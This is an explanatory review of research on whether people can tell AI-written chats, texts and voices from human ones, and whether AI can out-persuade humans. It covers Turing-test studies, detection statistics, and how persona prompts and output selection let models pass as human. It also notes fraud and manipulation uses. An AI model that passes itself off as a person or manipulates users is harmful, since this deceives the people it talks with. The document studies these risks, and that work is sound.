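# Whether people can tell when AI persuasion passes as human, and why detection may fail

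## The two thresholds and the judgements people have to make

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most current work on it concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies in ordinary language. A political campaign can use an LLM to argue with voters, a health service can use one to persuade smokers to quit, and a fraudster can use one to befriend people. People have some defences, such as asking who is talking, what that party wants and whether the argument holds up. Would people know if AI systems became persuasive enough to overcome those defences?

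A machine may become hard to tell from a person or very good at changing minds, and neither requires the other.

### Passing and persuading

The idea of testing whether a machine can pass for a person goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. The messages are typed so that the interrogator can judge only the conversation, not voice or appearance. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

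Later researchers usually have the interrogator choose between a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, count a machine as passing if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human. The passing threshold is therefore the point at which judges in a stated setting identify the machine no better than by guessing. The definition includes the setting because five minutes of typing is a different test from a month of correspondence. Turing's own forecast was milder, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing. LLMs have since gone further, at least with a persona prompt (an instruction to adopt a human character and style). When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had such a prompt, Jones and Bergen's interrogators took it for the human in 73%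 of games.

The persuasion threshold is the point at which an AI system changes minds at least as much as a stated group of human persuaders. Its best-known forecast is a social media post of 25 October 2023 by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces. Altman expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have "some very strange outcomes". He gave no evidence and did not say which humans he was comparing AI with. Superhuman could mean better than a telephone canvasser or better than the best trial lawyer, so the definition needs to name a group. The evidence already favours AI over one such group, experienced campaigners. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites a preprint in which chatbots were better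 than these campaigners at getting people to give money.

A system can cross the passing threshold without persuading anyone. Suppose a chatbot joins a gardening forum under the name Margaret and writes about slugs and late frosts for months. When a researcher asks members to pick the machine out of a list of regulars, they do no better than chance. The chatbot also argues, rather badly, for a new parking scheme, and members who read those posts end up with the same opinions of the scheme as members who didn't.

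Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website under a banner reading "automated service", and no patient mistakes it for a nurse. Of the patients who hear nothing from the clinic, 40% book a flu vaccination, compared with 46% of those who talk to a nurse and 49% of those who talk to the assistant. With the clinic's nurses as the stated group, the assistant has crossed the persuasion threshold, even though it would lose Turing's game immediately. Perfect detection would make no difference at this clinic, because patients already know the assistant is a machine.

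### Three judgements for a person, one for a society

A person who receives a message has three things to judge. Source detection is judging whether the message's author or the conversation partner is a machine or a person. Influence detection is noticing that someone or something is steering one's choice or opinion. Argument evaluation is judging whether the claims are true and support the conclusion.

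These judgements require different kinds of evidence rather than one general skill of alertness. Style and timing may reveal that a machine is writing. To notice steering, a person needs some idea of what the other side wants and what it has left out, and to check an argument they need facts from outside the conversation. Someone can have the first kind of evidence without the others.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, it would probably be catastrophic for users' relationship with the product. If this happened, a traveller using ChatGPT would correctly identify the source as a machine. But to notice the steering, she would need to know about the payment or have the better hotel for comparison, and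 the reply would contain neither.

People can also evaluate an argument soundly and completely fail to notice that they are being influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A patient can look up the survival rate, confirm that the surgeon told the truth, and still be swayed by the wording.

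Noticing the influence is not enough to judge whether an argument is sound. The reader of a campaign leaflet knows what the sender wants, but this doesn't help her judge the claim that hospital waiting times have doubled. It may even mislead her, if she rejects a true figure because of who printed it. Failing to detect the source is not always harmful, since the gardeners who took Margaret for a neighbour could still see that the case for the parking scheme was poor.

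In the same interview, Altman raised another difficulty with detecting influence. People often catch steering by asking what the other party wants. Altman worried about a single model that talks with the whole world, learns from it, and "subtly convinces you of something" without any intention behind it, in which case there would be no motive to find. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Neither man offered data, and experience with students is limited evidence about people in general, but Cowen's doubt is serious and experiments can test it.

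The fourth judgement belongs to a society: whether AI systems in general have passed one of the thresholds. No single conversation can settle this. Turing saw that it would take many interrogators and a count of how often they were right. He also made a separate forecast about opinion, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. The two forecasts could come apart. Interrogators might fail while educated opinion stayed where it was, or opinion might shift on the strength of publicity while interrogators did fine. (Turing began his paper by calling it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll.)

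A society's correct general judgement about AI persuasion does not by itself help its members judge particular messages. A published trial may show that chatbots argue better than canvassers, but its readers still cannot tell whether a message they receive came from a chatbot or whether its claims are true. People can also judge some messages correctly and still reach the wrong general view. Thousands of people who have each caught a clumsy bot may agree that bots are easy to catch, because they don't know how many they missed.

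### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the worry about AI influence is about manipulation. According to Simon, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation skips that process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly holds that rational persuasion works only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, the clinic's assistant persuades if it explains the risks of flu accurately, and manipulates if it invents a local outbreak.

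Writers differ on what "persuasion" covers. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses it as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, does the same, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably use both rational persuasion and manipulation. A trial that counts changed minds therefore does not by itself show how many people changed their minds for reasons that would stand up to scrutiny.

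The idea that manipulation "bypasses" reason is also hard to define. If it means skipping deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then flattery and guilt trips don't count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers that definition too strict. A popular alternative, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly regards influence as most dangerous when people do not fully realise it is shaping their judgement. But most people would call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hardly hidden.

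Conversely, the bypassing test counts some innocent cases as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of testimony, which people often accept because they trust the source, without consciously reasoning about the content. Someone who takes a chatbot's word for a train time does this without being manipulated. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* expresses doubt that any bright line exists for the choice of which true facts to mention.

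The distinction is clear for the honest explanation and the invented outbreak, but blurred for many cases in between. It also does not correspond exactly to the judgements people have to make. A person may spot a guilt trip at once and still give in to it, and an honest argument can seriously mislead someone if it leaves out something important. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* makes this last point about rational persuasion in general.

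### How researchers keep score

Experimenters measure persuasion against a control group of people assigned at random to receive no persuasion, or a message on an unrelated subject. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion or behaviour, in percentage points, between the people who received the persuasion and the control group. At the invented clinic it is 6 points for the nurses and 9 for the assistant. In what Simon calls probably the largest public study of its kind, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political topics with 19 language models. Afterwards, their attitudes differed from the control group's by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which could mean that many people moved slightly or a few moved a lot. This average does not show whether the models reached the persuasion threshold, because testing that requires human persuaders to compare them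 with.

Measuring source detection requires two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI-made items that a judge calls AI-made. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls AI-made. A judge who guesses blindly has equal rates, whether they are high or low.

Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory, which they first developed for studies of perception such as hearing faint tones. The theory supposes that every item gives the judge some impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary, and those from human-made items overlap with those from AI-made ones. The judge sets a bar somewhere and says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Performance therefore has two ingredients: how far apart the two sets of impressions lie, and where the bar stands. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory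 measures*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.50 sits at zero, 0.60 at about +0.25 and 0.40 at about −0.25. A judge with H = 0.60 and F = 0.40 thus has d′ = 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.51 before rounding, and c = 0. This judge has slight but real skill and no leaning towards either answer. A positive c means a leaning towards "human". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

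Four invented judges take a balanced test, with as many AI-made items as human-made ones:

| Judge | H | F | Share correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Slow to accuse | 0.31 | 0.16 | 57.5% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Calls everything human | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 by convention | extreme, towards "human" |
| Calls everything AI | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 by convention | extreme, towards "AI" |

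The even-handed judge and the slow accuser have almost the same skill, but the slow accuser identifies about half as many AI-made items. The judge who calls everything human gets every human-made item right and every AI-made item wrong, and so scores 50%. This judge's d′ can't be calculated directly because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers take d′ as zero when the two rates are both 0 or both 1.

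Percentages correct can therefore mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory for faces in which two people have the same d′ of 2.0, but one scores 84% and the other 74% because the lower scorer is more willing to say "seen it before". The problem is worse outside a balanced test, because the base rate, the share of items in a setting that are AI-made, also matters. If only one item in ten is AI-made, the judge who calls everything human scores 90%. The even-handed judge still scores 60%, but only 6 of every 42 items this judge calls AI-made actually are.

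Turing's game avoids part of this problem because the interrogator compares two candidates side by side and must choose one. There is no bar to set, so the share of correct choices is a fair measure of skill. But scores from the two formats need converting before they can be compared. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the even-handed judge who scores 60% on single items would get about 64% in side-by-side choices, and Turing's 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. The theory assumes that impressions follow a bell curve and are equally spread out for both kinds of item. These assumptions may not hold, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful.

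The same tally works for the other two judgements, with "steering" or "unsound" in place of "AI-made". It is harder to make for steering, because someone must first decide which messages count as steering.

Finally, calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators was 87% sure that GPT-4.5 was the human, because it had "human vibes", whereas the actual human had "human imitation vibes". One such mistake is little evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated judge who claims 87% confidence should be wrong 13 times in a hundred. Detecting overconfidence takes many verdicts. Calibration matters here because it affects whether people would know that they can't tell a machine from a human. Suppose two judges each get half their answers right, but one reports 50% confidence and the other 85%. The machine has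 crossed the passing threshold with both, but only the first judge is aware of being unable to tell it from a human.

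## Telling a machine from a person when asked to

People should find it easiest to tell a machine from a person when they know a machine may be present and their only task is to detect it. Most experiments put their judges in this position, so the results are close to the best that ordinary readers and chat users could do. Someone whose new online friend asks for a loan might still do better than a volunteer taking part for course credit, because they have more at stake.

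### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full account of the games with GPT-4.5 in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. This journal article, from May 2026, adds a longer test to their March 2025 preprint.

The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with another participant and a machine on a split screen, and knew that exactly one was a person. The interrogator wrote first in each chat. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence in the choice and gave a reason. Nobody learned after a round whether the choice was right. The analysis covers 1,023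 games, with a median of eight messages and a median length of 4.2 minutes.

GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played in two versions. Jones and Bergen told the plain version that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. They added a persona prompt for the other version. They had chosen these models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts, so the interrogators faced strong opponents rather than typical ones. The interrogators also faced two weaker opponents: OpenAI's older GPT-4o without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

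The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

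ELIZA was included to check that the judges were not just guessing. If they had been choosing at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games, and a score of 50% for an LLM would have meant nothing. The judges identified ELIZA as the machine 77% of the time. Even some of their mistakes were reasoned, because they picked ELIZA as the human for being sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

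Older LLMs were easier to detect. In earlier three-party tests that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

### Right about the difference, wrong about the human

GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that interrogators were right in only 27% of games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They noticed a difference between the two witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their d′ was about −0.87, which is further from zero than the 0.74 in Turing's forecast but has the opposite sign. Someone who noticed the same things and chose the other witness would have won 73% of the games. The interrogators had no chance to discover this because they got no feedback.

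GPT-4.5 therefore crossed the passing threshold without being strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen don't think this should count as a failure, because people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, and if two real people competed as witnesses, one of them might win most of the games. That seems fair, although only GPT-4.5 received a character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched it if they had received one too.

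Interrogators judge each witness against their own idea of how people and machines write, so a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Scores could also change while the machines stay the same, if people come to expect something different of them.

LLaMa's 56% looks closer to true indistinguishability, but it averages two different results. Students picked LLaMa as the human in 45% of games, which is within the range expected by chance, but online participants did so in 65%, which is above that range. Students were better than online participants at identifying every machine. Jones and Bergen think this may be because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, students usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students.

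### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's job or day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected questions about chess and mathematics.

Interrogators tended to favor less useful questions. Asking about the weather or about human experiences tended to work worst. Jones and Bergen point out that LLMs are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy to imitate. Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a familiar trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions. Few did either, and those who did may just have been better judges. The results give this explanation some support. With every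 strategy but one, the students were more accurate than the online participants, so part of their skill must have been in interpreting the answers.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many gave only a gut feeling. They were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or a witness's ignorance of something any AI should know.

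Neither knowledge of how LLMs work nor frequent chatbot use consistently helped participants, and age made no consistent difference. Students who believed they had judged well did somewhat better than other students, but among the online participants this belief was unrelated to performance.

### Longer games

The five-minute limit comes from Turing, but five minutes is a short time to get to know a stranger. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study, in which 205 people from Prolific had to chat for a full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa 56% of 151, and ELIZA 17% of 95. Interrogators again did no better than guessing against the two LLMs.

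The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among online participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. In the five-minute study, interrogators also tended to identify LLaMa correctly more often in longer games. But within the 15-minute study, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. GPT-5's lower score compared with GPT-4.5 isn't evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too.

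The objection that the chats were too short is weaker now but still stands, because judges who failed with fifteen minutes might succeed with an hour or a month of letters. Jones and Bergen list tests lasting one or several hours as future work.

### Who writes the persona?

Another objection is that the models pass only when told to play a persona. Dolan (2026) lists this among the study's limitations in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Without the persona prompt, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa as machines almost two-thirds of the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

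This objection is serious if the test is supposed to measure the machine's intelligence, because some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. It is much weaker as reassurance about deception, since a fraudster can write a prompt once and use it on thousands of people. The plain version is a better guide to machines that nobody has tried to disguise, but even then online participants were right only 58% of the time about GPT-4.5 and 53% about LLaMa, and neither figure is reliably better than guessing.

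A Finnish experiment weakens the objection further. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for a convincing imitator. They used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a possible clue, though they acknowledge not knowing how much it helped.

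The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the machine would fail, because LLMs are trained on far less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard, and Finns are heavy users of AI. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026. Each put written questions to a person and to the machine, saw both answers side by side, and gave a verdict after every question and again at the end. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

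The judges performed at about chance level, but the sample was small. With 33 definite verdicts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The experiment gives no evidence that using Finnish helped its speakers spot the machine, but it cannot rule out that they have some skill. It does show that a current model can write a workable persona for itself, which Bergen's remark about the older models left in doubt.

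In 23 of the verdicts that judges gave after single questions, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. The judges' command of their own language misled them, because they assumed that a machine could not write the way people talk. They did somewhat better when they relied on the known weaknesses of LLMs, or on signs of a personal history such as memories and tastes.

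That last result seems to conflict with the American one, in which questions about human experiences were among the least useful. But Jones and Bergen measured how well each kind of question worked, whereas Segersven and Henttonen mainly looked at judges' reasons for each verdict. The topic of a question may not be the reason for the verdict, since a judge can ask about someone's childhood and then decide based on a missing comma.

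The Finnish games may not settle the worry about short chats. They had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions and was answering another judge's questions at the same time.

### Groups and voices

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tested detection in groups, where people often meet strangers online. They put participants into chat rooms of four for three minutes without telling them how many of the others were human, then asked everyone to name the humans. The seventeen people who took part had an overall accuracy of 72.1%, which looks good for human judges of text.

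The judges' 72% accuracy is probably much weaker evidence of detection than it looks. They identified 66% of the humans, but only half of the members they called human were human. According to Di Maio and colleagues, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and no machine, so blind guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. It is hard to see how 72% of the answers could have met that standard when half of the "human" labels were wrong. If the 72% instead counts verdicts on individual members, the three figures imply that about 28% of those members were human, and calling every member a machine would also have scored 72%.

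The models in these rooms were small ones that anyone can download, and their messages were more than three times as long as people's. However the 72% is interpreted, we can infer little from it about a stronger model in a group chat.

There is better evidence that people can tell a machine from a person when they can hear it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers in conversation with nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen and answer aloud. They mixed these recordings with conversations between people and with scripted dialogues in synthetic voices. In an online game, 397 listeners made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human, and were right about 73% of the time. No system came close to passing as human. The most convincing fooled listeners in 31% of cases, and the least convincing in 7%.

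Listeners correctly identified the speech systems as machines 84% of the time and mistook real people for machines 30% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 1.5, roughly three times that of an unbiased judge who scores 60% on a balanced test. The scripted synthetic dialogues were harder to detect, and 36% of them passed for human.

The systems came close to human levels in logic and in remembering what the other speaker had said, but their rhythm was too regular, their emotion was flat, and they agreed and apologised too readily. These look like faults that engineers could reduce. Li and colleagues had collected the listeners' judgements by September 2025, so the result may already overstate how well listeners can detect such systems. However, the study may also have made detection harder, because listeners heard short recordings and could not ask questions, and the researchers had removed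 the dialogues in which a system admitted what it was.

### Reading without asking

Readers of an article or a post cannot ask questions or hear a voice either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28%, among 20 university instructors judging translations into Arabic, to 100%, among two poetry critics who both identified the AI-made poem. Seventeen of the studies, with 2,285 people in all, reported no confidence that people beat chance. Six, with 916 people, reported that people do beat chance, and the rest did not clearly support either conclusion.

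Voices were easiest to judge and text was hardest. Ramos derived 34 accuracy estimates from the studies, each with a margin of error. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and only two of the 24 for text. One of those two came from people who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot. Their accuracy was 85%, compared with 52% without the warning.

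The count for text makes readers look worse at detection than they are. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many items each one judged, and ten of the text studies had 20 judges or fewer. In one, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-made personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because there were only two judges, the margin is so wide that this result is counted among the 22 that are not clearly better than guessing.

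Ramos did not combine the studies into a single estimate because they differed too much in what they tested and how. The search also covered only one database and stopped after the first 1,200 of 22,541 records. But for application essays, theses and scientific papers, average accuracy in the review was 58%, weighted by sample size, which suggests slight skill. In one of these studies, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-made thesis excerpts and 64% of the human-made ones. Their false-alarm rate was therefore 36% and their d′ about 0.53. This is better than chance but would be of little use to a lecturer deciding whether to accuse a student.

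People did no better in larger studies. In 2024, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, asked over 1,000 people to tell bots from humans in discussion threads, and the participants did poorly. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgements of news texts by 1,054 people. Their average ratings of human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is almost nothing, and none of the six LLMs stood out as easy to detect. Unlike the Finnish test, this study was large enough that even a modest ability to tell the texts apart should have shown up.

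Political posts may be a little easier to identify, though the evidence is incomplete. UA.News' *Study participants recognized AI-generated posts in only 58.6% of cases* summarises *Der Spiegel*'s account of a Georgetown University study. The researchers collected 696 posts about the 2024 debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from X, Truth Social, YouTube and TikTok, and had six AI models write another 1,690. The 1,122 participants recognised 58.6% of the AI-made posts. They did better with posts from TikTok than with posts from X, and they more often judged negative posts to be human-written.

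UA.News describes 58.6% as slightly better than random guessing, but gives no false-alarm rate to support that. If participants also called 58.6% of the human-made posts AI-made, they could not tell the two apart. Their d′ would be about 0.43 if they mislabeled 41.4% of the human-made posts, and about 0.74 if they mislabeled 30%. Even the false-alarm rate would not fully establish how well participants could tell the difference, because the researchers could not rule out that some of the posts they had collected were AI-made.

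### Would better judges do better?

The interrogators in the chat experiments were not chosen for their skill at spotting machines. Jones and Bergen found that knowledge of LLMs made no consistent difference, but people who reported knowing a lot about chatbots in an exit survey were not necessarily experts. Jones and Bergen have not yet recruited specialists in AI or psychology, offered rewards for correct answers, or let people practise with feedback, and they say any of these might change the result.

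How much expertise helps people tell AI writing from human writing depends on the subject. In studies that Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced surgeons were right about the authorship of research papers in their field only 54% of the time, and 45 licensed therapists could not tell AI-made psychological advice from that of human experts. But in *Can Humans Tell?*, people with relevant expertise judged more accurately. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the LLM handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know those things from experience, while a surgeon reading a competent paper may have no comparable private knowledge to test it against.

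Familiarity with AI was similarly linked to better detection in some tests but not others. In the speech test of Li and colleagues, accuracy rose from 64% among the listeners least familiar with AI to 79% among the most familiar, but familiarity gave no consistent advantage in the American text games. One possible reason is that the speech systems still had patterns that regular users would recognise, whereas a persona prompt tells an LLM to write differently from the assistant those users know. This would also fit the finding that some frequent LLM users detect AI-written articles very well.

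## The signs people look for, and why experience seldom corrects them

A reader cannot see who wrote a text, so she judges by features such as a spelling mistake or a mention of the writer's children. She believes that people make slips and that machines have no children, so she takes either feature as a sign of a human writer. She misjudges the text when she relies on a feature that is at least as common in AI writing as in human writing. She will probably not notice the error, because the feature really is in the text.

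### What readers looked for in online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied how people judge strangers' online self-descriptions. They collected real profiles from Airbnb, a site for freelance workers and the dating site OkCupid, and trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar ones. They then ran six experiments with 4,600 people. The accuracy figures are dated because these models predate ChatGPT, but the experiments show in unusual detail how the errors arose.

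In the three main experiments, participants read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. Participants who could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least nine out of twelve right did no better, and neither did those who were told after each answer whether it was correct.

The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, yet their accuracy was close to 50%, so they must have shared some mistaken beliefs. To identify these beliefs, Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles that seemed repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical. The table shows how often they marked each fault. The last column shows what a hypothetical judge would score on a balanced test by answering "AI" whenever someone marked that fault and "human" otherwise.

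| Fault | Marked in AI-made profiles | Marked in human-made profiles | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12.7% | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Nonsense | 13.6% | 9.6% | 52.0% |
| Grammatical issues | 14.8% | 19.6% | 47.6% |

Participants in the main experiments took repetition, nonsense, bad grammar, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine. They were right about repetition and nonsense, but the other three were more common in the human profiles. They also took family stories and the word "I" as signs of a person, although these were no more typical of people than of the models.

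A simple rule using only the marks for nonsense and repetition identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which pooled the marks of two or three readers for each profile. Still, the profiles contained some usable evidence, and people lost its benefit by also relying on signs that were worthless or misleading.

Shared mistakes are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues had their models write many new profiles, used a program to predict which ones people would take for human, and kept the top fifth. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. The selection step had matched the output to what readers expected of a person, without making the models any better at writing. The persona prompt may have done something similar for GPT-4.5 in the live chats.

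### Mistaking good writing for human writing

Nonsense is a much less useful sign of machine writing now that models write fluently. Readers often prefer the models' prose, so those who expect people to write better than machines will often mistake the machine's text for the human one.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University took three short stories by professional authors and had ChatGPT write three counterparts. Their first experiment had 1,682 participants, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Each participant read one story and was told, truthfully or not, who had written it. Their preprint, *Bot or not*, reports that participants found the AI-written stories better and more absorbing, but rated stories of either kind higher if they believed a person had written them.

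Two further experiments gave people one story of each kind and asked which was which. TVN24's Polish article *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports the results from the published version, with 39.93% accuracy among 424 people and 51.97% among 481. The preprint says accuracy was no better than chance, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the lower figure as below chance. If each of the 424 people made one choice between two stories, guessing would produce a score that low in fewer than one in ten thousand experiments. Many readers would then have made the same kind of mistake as GPT-4.5's interrogators. But there were only three pairs of stories, so one misleading pair could have lowered the score, and accuracy in the other experiment was close to 50%.

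According to Weisberg, the AI-made stories tended to state their message outright, while the human writers left readers to infer it from what the characters said and did. She thinks this made the AI versions easier to follow, but it may also make them easier to detect. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a preprint on more than 50,000 AI-made stories, which found that they over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots with a single thread. Readers who enjoy that clarity and attribute it to a human writer are treating a sign of AI writing as evidence against it.

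Readers can sometimes tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications of moral and other choices and judged whether a person or an LLM had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance, though below 75%.

### A Czech experiment with feedback

If people hold wrong beliefs about AI writing, telling them when they are wrong might help. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested this on 254 native Czech speakers, most of them volunteers or students from a university participant pool.

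The researchers started with human-written Czech texts, ranging from blogs to fiction. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each and told it to continue in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of the machine's continuation next to about 100 words of the author's own text. They chose which was easier to read, then which they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence in the second choice from 1 to 7. Everyone judged 17 such pairs, plus three to check attention. One randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the other saw their results only at the end.

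The group without feedback was right 55.4% of the time (margin of error 52.0% to 58.7%), and the group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (62.4% to 67.8%). Under the usual assumptions, these side-by-side scores correspond to about 54% and 61% on texts shown one at a time. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group, while the other group showed no measurable improvement with practice.

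Both groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. These averages are close to the middle of the scale, so participants don't seem to have been overconfident in general. But the group without feedback made the most errors when they chose 7, the highest confidence level, and were then right less than half the time. They also answered faster when they felt sure. A few people in this group were consistently wrong.

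Feedback removed this pattern. At confidence levels of about five and above, participants who received feedback were more accurate than equally confident participants who did not. It is less certain that feedback made confidence a good guide to accuracy, because the link between the two within the feedback group was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Participants found the AI-made text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one, which may explain some of their confidence. Feedback weakened this belief but didn't eliminate it. Participants also expected machines to write in a formal, carefully prepared style, like officials or scientists. This expectation made them more accurate when GPT-4o wrote that way and less accurate when the human author did.

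Jakesch and colleagues also gave people feedback, and it had no effect. Their participants saw only 12 profiles, one at a time, whereas the Czech readers could compare two continuations of the same passage and see which was which. The profiles may also have contained fewer signs to learn, because the models had trained on thousands of similar ones, while GPT-4o had only a 500-word sample and an instruction. The researchers had also set GPT-4o to choose the most likely next word every time, which tends to make a model repeat itself. In one continuation, a mushroom expert says he loves mushrooms, then their smell, shape and colours, then how they appear after rain.

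The Czech experiment took place in one sitting with one model, so it doesn't show that the skill would last a month or work on another model's writing.

### The people who could tell

How often the Czech participants used LLMs made no difference to their accuracy. In the Villanova experiments, people who said they knew AI well did better than others, while people who said they knew literature well did not. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) suggests that the results may be mixed because what people use the models for matters more than how often they use them.

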